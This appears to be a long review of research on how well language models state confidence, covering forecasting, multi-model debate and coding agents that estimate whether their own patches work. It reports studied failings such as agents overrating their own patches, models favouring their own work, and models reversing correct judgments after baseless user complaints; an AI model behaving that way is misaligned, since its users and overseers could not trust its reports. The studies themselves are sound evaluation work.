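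Newer models don't seem to gain much from being asked for similar cases. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 predict the results of economics studies from researchers' preregistered plans. Neither prompting for a reference class of similar cases nor prompting for a mixture of scenarios systematically improved accuracy. The forecasts were already good, with GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error at 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect found in the other studies.

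The models' 80% intervals also contained close to 80% of the results, a much closer match than in the tests by Hobor and colleagues. The prompt wording may have helped, since Vivalt explicitly told the models to allow for both uncertainty about the effect and sampling error.

### Token probabilities after a written rationale

Forecasts can also come from token probabilities, but writing a rationale first distorts these probabilities, as it does on multiple-choice questions. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested stated and token forecasts on 1,614 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and Polymarket, a prediction market. For the stated forecast, the model gave a probability. For the token forecast, it wrote a rationale and then "Yes" or "No", and the researchers divided the token probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes"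 and "No". Each table cell gives the score for the stated forecast, then the score for the token forecast.

| Model | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.157 → 0.265 | 0.119 → 0.265 | 0.655 → 0.656 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 → 0.232 | 0.111 → 0.230 | 0.661 → 0.664 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 → 0.222 | 0.164 → 0.220 | 0.633 → 0.619 |

Token forecasts ranked events about as well as stated ones but were much worse calibrated. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the rationale, which they say strengthens the model's preference for one outcome and so pushes the probability of "Yes" toward 0 or 1. The scores support the claim that the probabilities were extreme. If every forecast were exactly 0 or 1, the Brier score and ECE would both equal the share of wrong forecasts. For Llama that share was 27.4%, and both scores were 0.265. The researchers didn't repeat the test without a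 rationale, so they haven't shown that it causes the extreme probabilities, but Yaldiz and colleagues found the same near certainty after written reasoning on other tasks.

Two methods that don't change the prompt improved forecasts in this study. Averaging ten stated forecasts from Qwen3-32B improved its AUROC from 0.661 to 0.700, its Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143 and its ECE from 0.111 to 0.097. Platt scaling cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.164 to 0.094.

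Recalibration was less dependable on questions from a new source. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, Platt scaling raised ECE from 0.116 to 0.146 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.097 to 0.148 for Qwen3-32B. A good prompt could work better than Platt scaling here, but the 38-prompt study gives little reason to expect that any of the prompts it tested would.

### Finding what a forecast turns on

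Objections may fail to improve a forecast because they address the wrong questions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can name the factual questions their forecasts will depend on. It defines a crux as a question that repeated forecasts of the same event answer differently and whose answer could change the conclusion.

For 15 events from Metaculus, they used eleven prompts to ask for cruxes in advance. The devil's advocate prompt has the model make the strongest case for yes, then attack that case and argue for no, and finally list the facts on which the two sides differ. The premortem prompt has the model imagine that the consensus forecast proved badly wrong, first because it was too high and then because it was too low, and look for the mistaken assumption. This task is more specific than the premortem in the 38-prompt study,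 which asked how each outcome might come about.

The researchers compared these predicted cruxes with the real disagreements among about 30 forecasts of each event. They pooled the two lists, grouped questions that meant the same thing, and found that 40% of the groups contained questions from both lists. When they randomly shuffled which list each question belonged to, the figure was 71%, so the predicted cruxes matched the real ones much less often than expected by chance.

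For these events, the model may have lacked the relevant facts, because it predicted cruxes from the question alone while the forecasts drew on web searches. In a second test, on 59 college basketball games, the model read all the scouting reports that its forecasts would use. With five other prompts, the overlap was 13%, compared with 39% after shuffling. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, the model predicted that one crux would be whether free throws would decide the game. The forecasts actually differed on questions such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

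Reber and colleagues pooled the answers to their Metaculus prompts, so the result doesn't show how well the devil's advocate or the premortem prompt works alone. They also didn't measure whether either prompt changes calibration, and most of the models that predicted cruxes were small. But the result suggests one reason why a list of objections might not improve a forecast. A model can write sensible objections that have little to do with the assumptions its forecast depends on.

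Cruxes extracted from a single finished forecast came closer to the real disagreements. The overlap was 19% for the basketball games, compared with 25% after shuffling, and no lower than chance for the Metaculus events. This may favor asking for objections after the model has written out a forecast, when its assumptions can be challenged, and then having it revise the probability. The self-critique prompt in the 38-prompt study followed roughly that order and changed the Brier score by only −0.004, but it asked for "errors or omissions" in general. A more specific prompt would ask which factual assumption, if false, would change the forecast most, and how likely that assumption is to be false.

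## Debate and peer review between models

A second model may catch mistakes that the first misses when reviewing its own work. Several studies have therefore had models exchange arguments before stating their final confidence.

Models exchange arguments in two ways, and papers often call both debate. In a debate with assigned sides, the experimenter gives each model a position to defend, and the model can't switch. In a free exchange, each model starts with its own answer, reads the others' reasoning and may revise. Defending an assigned side resembles the task in experiments that Koehler reviewed, in which people who had to explain a claim became more confident in it. A free exchange is closer to peer review, and it can change a model's answer as well as its confidence.

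### Debates with assigned sides

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions, such as whether voters should be able to recall US state governors. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and DeepSeek's chat model. Each debater wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech it privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Each condition had 60 debates, and in most conditions every model debated a copy of itself.

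This design can measure average overconfidence even if nobody knows who won. Exactly one side wins each debate, so calibrated ratings would average 50% across both sides.

| Condition | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates with both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
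| Copies, ratings made public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Copies, prompt states 50% odds | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

In debates between different models, overconfidence grew from 23 points to 33, even though each side had read two speeches against its case by the end. When models debated copies of themselves, overconfidence started lower but rose about as much. For comparison, Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which US college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average.

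When the prompt stated that each copy had exactly a 50% chance of winning, the average rating still rose by 7 points, though o3-mini and QwQ-32B started and ended at about 50%. Roughly half of the average rise came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which had started too low, at 36% and 43%, so part of the rise was a correction. The paper's appendix also includes the 50% odds in the prompt for the condition with public ratings, but its tables label that condition as not mentioning them. If the appendix is right, stating the odds doesn't always bring ratings down.

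The format of the debates may explain some of the escalation. The rebuttal template had a section on why the speaker's side would win, and the closing template required an explanation of why its evidence was stronger. So a model had just argued for its own victory when it rated its chances. It also hadn't seen its opponent's latest speech. The researchers didn't test a format without these features, so they can't separate the effect of reading opposing arguments from that of writing supporting ones.

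They also framed the ratings as bets in which the winner collects both stakes. Under these rules, the best stake is generally not the probability of winning. One model reasoned that its copy would bet high and that it should therefore "bet the maximum amount to get the max dividend". Such tactics probably explain little of the overconfidence, though. In an automated check, only 3.1% of bets in debates between different models were higher than the model's private reasoning implied, compared with 11.6% in ordinary debates between copies.

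A high rating in this experiment means that the model expects to win the debate, not that it thinks its side is right. The motions also have no agreed right answer. The experiment shows that models misjudged their chances of winning, but it doesn't show that debating made them more confident in false claims.

It is also unclear whether the ratings separated winners from losers, because there was no reliable record of who won. A panel of AI judges was unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates between different models and favored the side opposing the motion in 71.7% of them.

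Evidence from questions with right answers suggests that assigning models opposing sides can also harm accuracy. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) tests a method in which one model must oppose the other's answer and a moderator decides. This method was less accurate than a free exchange in seven of eight combinations of models and question sets. With GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4, for example, it scored 66.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 73.8% for the free exchange. The paper reports that the opposing model gave wrong answers to questions it could otherwise have answered correctly. The moderator may account for some of the difference, since the free exchange had none.

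### Considering why the opponent could win

Prasad and Nguyen tried several prompt changes in debates between copies of the same model. In one, they told each copy to think through why it would win and to "explicitly consider why your opponent could win". This is close to asking people for one supporting and one opposing reason, as Koriat and colleagues did.

| Prompt | After opening | After closing | Rise |
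|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.1% | 75.2% | 11.1 points |
| Consider why the opponent could win | 67.0% | 70.1% | 3.1 |
| Reason from a third-person perspective | 71.0% | 76.7% | 5.7 |
| The opponent is a highly skilled debater | 63.9% | 70.6% | 6.7 |
| The odds are exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 7.1 |

The final rating shows the benefit better than the smaller rise that Prasad and Nguyen emphasize. With the prompt about the opponent, models started higher than usual and ended at 70.1%, which is five points lower than with the ordinary prompt but still 20 points too high.

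Telling a model that it faced a highly skilled debater had almost the same effect on the final rating (70.6%) as asking it for opposing reasons. The request for reasons may therefore have worked mainly by hinting that the opponent was strong, rather than by making the model think of the opponent's arguments. In this experiment, stating the odds brought the final rating much closer to 50% than either of these prompts did.

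The results also varied by model. With the prompt about the opponent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rating rose from 58.3% to 60.0%, while o3-mini's rose from 70.0% to 77.9%.

### Peer review of forecasts

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 yes-or-no forecasting questions from a Metaculus tournament. Working in groups of three, each model made its own forecast, then read the other two forecasts with their reasoning and could revise. The prompt asked whether the others had raised evidence the model hadn't considered and whether their reasoning was convincing, and told it not to feel obligated to change its forecast.

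Some groups contained one copy of each model, and others contained three copies of the same model. The researchers prepared three pieces of background information for each question. They either gave all three to every group member or gave each member a different one.

The main measure was log loss, which depends on the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If $p_i$ is the forecast probability of yes and $y_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, then

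$$\text{Log loss}=-\frac1N\sum_i\left[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Lower log loss is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.69. Log loss penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score, which can't exceed 1. A forecast of 99% for an event that doesn't happen has a log loss of 4.61.

The researchers used the median of the three forecasts as the group's forecast both before and after the review, so the baseline already benefited from combining forecasts.

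| Group | Information | Log loss | p-value | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Shared | 0.501 → 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.162 → 0.153 |
| Mixed | Divided | 0.475 → 0.453 | 0.18 | 0.153 → 0.145 |
| Copies | Shared | 0.525 → 0.545 | 0.14 | 0.171 → 0.177 |
| Copies | Divided | 0.517 → 0.525 | 0.72 | 0.169 → 0.170 |

Peer review improved the forecasts of mixed groups of models but not those of groups of copies of the same model. The one significant improvement was small. Log loss fell by 0.020, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes rose from 60.6% to 61.8%. The Brier score fell by 0.009, compared with 0.003 for the simulated debate inside one model in the 38-prompt study.

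The evidence for this small benefit is modest. The researchers ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a p-value of 0.017 would narrowly miss the usual corrected threshold of 0.0125. They also didn't test whether mixed groups improved significantly more than copies did. But the two mixed conditions improved by almost the same amount, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

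The review had no clear effect on calibration. The researchers plotted forecasts against outcomes and saw no consistent difference between the curves before and after review. The plots are inconclusive because 202 forecasts leave few in each bin, and the study reports neither ECE nor AUROC.

Schneider and Schramm expected models with different information to gain the most from sharing it. But the background information didn't significantly improve the initial forecasts, so the models probably had little of value to share. Schneider and Schramm also suggest that copies of the same model gain nothing from reviewing each other's forecasts because they make the same errors.

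The arguments may not have caused the improvement. Suppose three models forecast 10%, 20% and 60%. The group's median forecast is 20% and the average is 30%. If each model moves halfway toward the average, the forecasts become 20%, 25% and 45%, and the median rises to 25% even though the arguments had no effect. To test for this, researchers could show some groups the other models' forecasts without the reasoning.

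### Discussion or averaging

When a debate improves on a single reply, the gain may come from having several replies rather than from the discussion. A fair test compares the debate with a vote among the models' first answers, or with an average of their first forecasts.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, compared debate with a vote on the models' first answers, using two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Five copies of a model answered each question, debated for five rounds and then voted. Across six question sets, debate was less accurate than the vote on first answers in nine of twelve comparisons. Qwen, for example, answered 72.7% of a set of commonsense questions correctly after debate and 80.8% with the vote on first answers. Debate did slightly better with both models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

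A mathematical result by Choi and colleagues (2025), which Zhu and colleagues build on, explains why copies might gain nothing from debate. In its model, every copy keeps a tally of the answers it has seen and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the tally. Suppose the tally has three votes for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so a copy is right 60% of the time. It then adds the answer of another copy, which is also right 60% of the time. The expected chance of a right answer is now

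$$0.6\times\frac46+0.4\times\frac36=0.6$$

which is the same as before. The tally tends to become more one-sided with each round, so the copies agree more often, but on average they are no more likely to be right. If a user took their agreement as a measure of confidence, it would become more overconfident as the debate went on.

The result assumes that copies give every answer equal weight, however good the argument for it. Debate could improve accuracy if sound arguments persuaded models more often than unsound ones.

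Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found large gains from debate on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and some may do either. The teams usually had three models, which discussed one character at a time and revised their answers. Teams solved 17% of four-character puzzles by voting on their first answers and 69% after debating. For eight-character puzzles, the share rose from 3% to 36%.

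Simple voting can't explain gains of this size, but the vote was an unusually weak baseline. On four-character puzzles, the average team member solved 35% alone, twice as many as the vote did, perhaps because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. The debate also used far more computation than the first answers, and a supervisor model such as GPT-5 broke ties. Wu and colleagues conclude that the strongest team member limits how well the team can do. The debate may therefore have mainly helped weaker models adopt a stronger model's answers, in which case a user could ask the stronger model instead.

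*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on confidence, from tests of 30 pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered, read the other's reasoning once, and could then keep its answer, adopt the other's or propose a new one. The table compares the better model of each pair before and after this exchange, using stated confidence. AUARC is the average accuracy as the least confident answers are progressively removed, so it depends on both accuracy and how well confidence ranks the answers.

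| Task | Change in labeling accuracy (F1) | Change in AUARC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | −4.8 points | −1.5 points | 0.149 → 0.169 |
| Judging a writer's stance (VAST) | −6.0 | −2.2 | 0.212 → 0.212 |
| Judging a writer's stance (EZStance) | −8.2 | −5.1 | 0.231 → 0.228 |
| Detecting hate speech (HatEval) | −3.3 | −8.4 | 0.241 → 0.246 |
| College exam questions (MMLU) | +4.4 | +8.4 | 0.237 → 0.214 |

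The exchange helped on exam questions but reduced accuracy on the other four tasks, where the right label is often open to interpretation. Letting models debate only when their first answers differed avoided most of the losses in accuracy. On the hate speech task, it turned a loss of 3.3 points into a gain of 4.8. Because the researchers recalibrated every model's confidence before scoring it, these results can't show whether the exchange improved or harmed the calibration of the models' stated confidence.

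They also developed a method that keeps a model's first answer unless the debate raises its confidence enough, and then combines the two models' confidence scores. With stated confidence, the method's AUARC was typically 4.7 points higher than the better single model's. To find out how much of this gain came from the debate, they also combined the models' first answers and confidence scores without any debate.

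The version without debate did almost as well as the full method. In the typical pair, the full method's AUARC was 0.45 points higher with stated confidence and 0.08 points higher with a measure based on token probabilities. Its Brier score was better by 0.0005 at most. These figures suggest that nearly all of the benefit came from having a second opinion rather than from discussing it, although the paper describes the version without debate as substantially less effective.

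### Variety among the models

Only mixed groups improved in the forecasting study, possibly because a second opinion is more useful when it doesn't repeat the errors of the first. Variety also seems to help in other debates, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the models' strength matters.

In the logic puzzles, a varied team of strong models did slightly better than a team of identical ones. Teams whose first answers had no clear majority also ended with about 8.5 percentage points more of the characters right, after the researchers adjusted for puzzle size, initial accuracy and other factors. When it started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34% of cases, but the smaller Flash-Lite did so in as few as 4%. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model can give too much weight to a single dissenting adviser, and weaker models seem to do the same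 with a majority.

Zhu and colleagues increased the variety of starting answers without using different models. They sampled ten answers from one model and started the debate with the five that included the most distinct answers. For Qwen, this raised the share of questions with at least one right answer in the starting set from 79% to 91%. Final accuracy was higher than with a simple vote in eight of twelve comparisons, but the vote used only five samples, so some of the gain may come from drawing ten. In ordinary debates, initial variety correlated only very weakly with improvement (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

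Selecting for variety also distorts agreement as a measure of confidence. If nine of the ten sampled answers are the same, agreement is 90%. The selected five would include the odd answer and four of the others, so their agreement would be only 80%. A developer who wants a confidence score should calculate it from all ten samples.

### Sharing confidence during a debate

Models in a debate usually see each other's answers and reasons, but not the signs of confidence that people partly rely on to judge an argument in conversation. When GPT-4o-mini debated Phi-4 and only one of them was right at first, they settled on the right answer less than half the time. Lin and Hooi therefore added a confidence score to each message, after recalibrating the scores on separate questions.

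Debate with stated confidence and Platt scaling was more accurate than debate without confidence in all eight combinations of models and question sets, by 2.9 to 4.8 percentage points. The decision rule may have contributed, because when the two models still disagreed at the end, the version with confidence took the more confident model's answer, while the version without it chose at random. But each model's own final accuracy also rose in every combination. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, went from 69.3% to 75.0% on the hard reasoning tasks. The confidence scores therefore seem to have helped the models decide when to change their answers.

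Showing confidence scores had no significant effect on the logic puzzles (an estimated gain of 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7). The results may differ because Wu and colleagues showed the models' own ratings without recalibrating them, and an overconfident model's high score can mislead the others. It therefore makes sense to recalibrate scores before sharing them, but the studies also differ in their tasks and models, and neither comparison isolates the effect of recalibration.

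Zhu and colleagues instead trained models to state their confidence more accurately and to use the confidence scores they saw. For each answer, the model received a reward for being right, minus a constant times its log loss. Debates between the trained copies were more accurate than a simple vote by the untrained model in 11 of 12 comparisons.

Extra training alone could have produced that result, so the researchers also trained a version to choose the best answer without rewarding it for good confidence. When both versions started from varied answers, the one trained on confidence was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. This is better evidence that good confidence scores help a debate, but the comparisons measured accuracy, so they don't show how well calibrated the final answers were.

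### Combining confidence after a debate

When two models agree at the end of a debate, a system still has to report one confidence score for their answer. If their scores were independent evidence, it could add their log-odds. Elahi and colleagues include a weight $w$ to allow for evidence that the models share:

$$\hat c=\sigma\big(w\,[\text{logit}(c_1)+\text{logit}(c_2)]\big)$$

If both models are 80% confident and their evidence is independent, $w$ is 1 and the combined confidence is 94%. But once the models have read each other's arguments, their evidence is no longer independent, and one may agree only because of the other's argument. Even without a debate, similar training can lead two models to the same mistake.

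The researchers fitted $w$ on questions with known answers, and in 118 of 120 cases it was below 1. The median was 0.65, which gives two models that are each 80% confident a combined confidence of 86%. The table shows the effect on stated confidence, averaged over the five tasks.

| Confidence reported after the debate | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One model's recalibrated score | 0.034 | 0.214 |
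| Both scores, combined as if independent | 0.112 | 0.213 |
| Both scores, combined with the fitted weight | 0.063 | 0.202 |

Treating the scores as independent more than tripled ECE compared with reporting one model's score. Using the fitted weight removed much of the increase, but ECE was still higher than with one model's score. Even so, the weighted combination had the best Brier score, because a second model's confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

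## Coding agents that estimate their own success

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps until it considers a task finished. It usually produces a patch, a set of changes to an existing program. If agents could estimate how likely their patches are to work, users could accept the promising ones and send the rest to a programmer. Researchers can score these estimates by running hidden tests that show whether each patch works.

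In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues compared several ways of asking a model to estimate its own chance of success on coding tasks. They used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that require changing an average of about 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the patches, and a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. The patches worked 35% of the time for GPT-5.2-Codex, 22% for Gemini 3 Pro and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

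### Estimates before and after the work

Before the work began, the estimating agent read the task and explored the code. After the work, an agent with an ordinary review prompt read the patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. Another version of the review prompt told the agent to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and report them before estimating. None of these agents could run code or change files.

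| Model | Estimate | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before the work | 35 points | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Ordinary review | 39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Bug search | 26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before the work | 77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Ordinary review | 55 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
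| Gemini 3 Pro | Bug search | 40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before the work | 37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Ordinary review | 34 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Bug search | 20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Ordinary reviewers estimated average success rates of 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude, which are 2 to 3.5 times the true success rates. Having reviewers search for bugs before giving an estimate lowered ECE for all three models. But every Brier score in the table is worse than the 0.25 that always estimating 50% would give.

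For all three models, the estimate made before the work had a higher AUROC than the ordinary review, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch sways the reviewer. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the agent gave a 45% chance of success because it would be hard to know the setting's exact name. The reviewer found the finished patch's logic sound and gave it 82%, but the patch failed. But the differences in AUROC are small, and the 95% intervals overlap heavily. For GPT, the intervals run from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

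When the researchers combined the two estimates by taking the higher one for each task, GPT had its best AUROC (0.68) but its worst ECE (0.44). Claude also had its best AUROC (0.65) and worst ECE (0.46). A developer who planned to recalibrate the estimates might prefer this combination to the bug search, but with only 100 tasks, its higher AUROC could be due to chance.

### What the search for bugs added

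In one task, the agent had to make a book identifier appear in search results from OpenLibrary, an online library catalog. Its patch added one line to fetch the identifier from the database. The ordinary reviewer noted that the line matched how the program handled similar identifiers, and estimated an 85% chance that the patch would work. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data and found that a later function that assembles the output would still omit the identifier. It estimated a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

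The paper's opening also describes a case where the bug-finding reviewer did less well. Reviewing another failed patch, which added a missing method, it dismissed its own concerns as minor and estimated an 85% chance of success, compared with 92% from the ordinary reviewer.

To see which case was more common, the researchers replaced the ordinary review with a bug search and measured how much confidence fell, separately for working and failing patches.

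| Model | Fall for working patches | Fall for failing patches | p-value for the difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 | 0.09 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

For GPT, the bug search lowered confidence almost equally for working and failing patches, so the improvement in ECE came entirely from a general drop in confidence. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more for failing patches, as it should if the search finds real faults. Neither difference was statistically significant, but only 22 of Gemini's patches and 27 of Claude's worked, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. This is the most direct test so far of whether asking for objections improves discrimination, and it suggests only that it may for some models.

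The bug search also took about 23 steps and cost $0.52 per patch, compared with 13 steps and $0.23 for the ordinary review, so part of any benefit may come from reading more code. A comparison with an ordinary review of the same length would have separated the effect of looking for bugs from the effect of a longer review.

Kaddour and colleagues also defend the bug search by citing agreement between models. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction (above or below 50%) for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug search, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. But a general drop in confidence could also produce this improvement. Gemini's estimates before starting work averaged 99%, so nearly all the agreement at that stage must have been on success. Once estimates fall below 50%, the models can agree on failure,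 which is the more common outcome.

### Whether the comparison with Platt scaling was fair

For GPT, the researchers also applied Platt scaling to the ordinary reviewer's estimates. This reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. They don't say whether they fitted the scaling on separate tasks. If they didn't, the 0.01 may understate the error on new tasks.

If the curve was fitted and scored on the same 100 tasks, an ECE near zero was almost guaranteed. The usual fitting method makes average confidence equal the success rate on the fitting tasks, here 35%. Because GPT's estimates barely separated working patches from failing ones, the fitted curve would give every patch a confidence close to 35%.

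A success rate measured on 100 tasks has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.35\times0.65/100}\approx0.048$. If one set of 100 tasks is used for fitting and another for scoring, the two success rates will typically differ by about five percentage points. By this rough estimate, the ECE on new tasks would be nearer 0.05 than 0.01. That is still much better than 0.30, so recalibration still beats the bug search for GPT, as long as the new tasks resemble the old ones.

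Later studies of agents have been more careful to separate the data used to fit Platt scaling from the data used to test it. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), which estimates success from a model's internal activations, fits its scaling without using the scoring tasks. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) fitted theirs on different software projects from those in the test and fixed the formula beforehand.

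### Doubt partway through the work

Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates of success when an agent had completed 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. They asked in the prompt whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. If the estimates fell mainly in runs that were going to fail, a user could stop those runs early.

| Model | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
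| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% → 63% → 47% | 0.32 → 0.32 → 0.19 | 0.53 → 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% → 80% → 67% | 0.65 → 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.49 → 0.64 → 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% → 37% → 17% | 0.31 → 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.62 → 0.52 → 0.52 |

Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. GPT's ECE at the last checkpoint was 0.19, well below the 0.30 from the bug search. But its AUROC was close to chance, so its confidence estimates were little help in choosing which runs to stop.

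Claude's confidence fell more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), a weak but statistically significant relationship in the wrong direction. By the last checkpoint, Claude was underconfident by ten points. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but the size of its drop in confidence was not significantly related to success.

This study scored each checkpoint separately, which avoids a problem that *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes. Suppose confidence falls by the same amount at every step of every run, and failed runs last longer. If a researcher pools the estimates from all steps, the lowest ones will come mostly from failed runs, and AUROC will be above chance even though confidence at any given step doesn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

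Not all models lose confidence partway through a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of programming problems. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail. Most of the OpenAI models improved as they worked.

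The two studies used different models, tasks, and questions. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent whether it would succeed, without mentioning confusion. Explicitly prompting an agent to look for signs of trouble may by itself lower its confidence, just as a request for objections can work as a hint.

### When a general drop is useful

Lower confidence can still help an agent that acts on its own estimates. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Past contracts and their results stayed in the conversation.

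Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half of the contracts, and its profits rose even though its AUROC did not improve. It was already somewhat better than chance at recognizing the tasks it could do, but it made little use of this ability while it accepted nearly every contract. Once it became more cautious, it turned down more of the tasks it would have failed. GPT-4.1 received the same kind of feedback but hardly changed its estimates, and its profits stayed near zero.

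The experiment shows that a uniform drop in confidence can be useful if the scores already contain some information and the agent compares them with a fixed threshold. Recalibration or a stricter rule for accepting contracts could have had the same effect.

### Reviewing a patch in a new conversation

Kaddour's reviewers assessed the patch in a new conversation, where it did not appear as their own earlier reply. Many coding tools have the agent assess its work in the same conversation where it wrote the code, so the ownership bias found in question answering could affect the estimate.

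In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench problems and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 when the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated the patch in its next reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. With GPT-5, rating in the same conversation raised scores mainly for incorrect patches, which made the ratings worse at separating correct patches from incorrect ones. Varying the budget for hidden reasoning gave no consistent improvement.

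Starting a new conversation therefore improves the ranking of the patches, which most prompts in this area do not clearly do. The AUROC of 0.99 may not hold in other settings, since reviewers on SWE-bench Pro were barely above chance. In Khullar's study, the models received the relevant files and wrote each patch in a single action, so the task was much simpler than a long agent run.

Starting fresh also doesn't remove a preference for familiar work. In a small test by Kaddour's group with 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average success estimate of 74% and Gemini's 51%. Gemini instead rated GPT's patches higher than its own, at 91% versus 72%. Both were also overconfident about each other's patches, so favoring their own work can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

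### Wording that moves the estimate without evidence

Reviewers often learn how bad a mistake would be before they give a probability. This should affect whether they accept a patch, but not their estimate of how likely it is to fail. Kudum and colleagues tested this with four models, including GPT-5.5, on 720 patches, half of which failed. They kept the patch and all the evidence the same but changed two lines, so that accepting a bad patch became ten times as bad as rejecting a good one.

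The stated probability of failure moved by 14 to 17 points on average, up for some patches and down for others. This exceeded the variation between replies to identical prompts by only two to seven points, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro the excess could have been zero. Still, the Brier score worsened by 0.032 on average. The new lines also stated the threshold for rejecting a patch, about 9.1%. In one set of 80 cases, Mistral-medium-3.5 gave exactly that number as its probability 37 times, but never in the matching cases without the threshold. A prompt that asks for a probability should therefore leave out the costs, and a program can apply them afterwards.

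In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026), five Gemini models, up to Gemini 4.0 Argon, judged whether patches met individual requirements. A user complaint with no failing example then lowered their confidence by about the same amount whether or not the patch met the requirement, though the strongest models lost more confidence when it did. The study covers over 10,000 judgments, a far larger sample than Kaddour's, and shows the same general drop in confidence that GPT's bug search produced.

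To remedy this, Bui has the agent write down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the complaint. The agent then receives this record along with a rule to change only what the complaint gives reason to doubt. After a baseless complaint, agents without the record reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments, while those with it reversed 0.02%.

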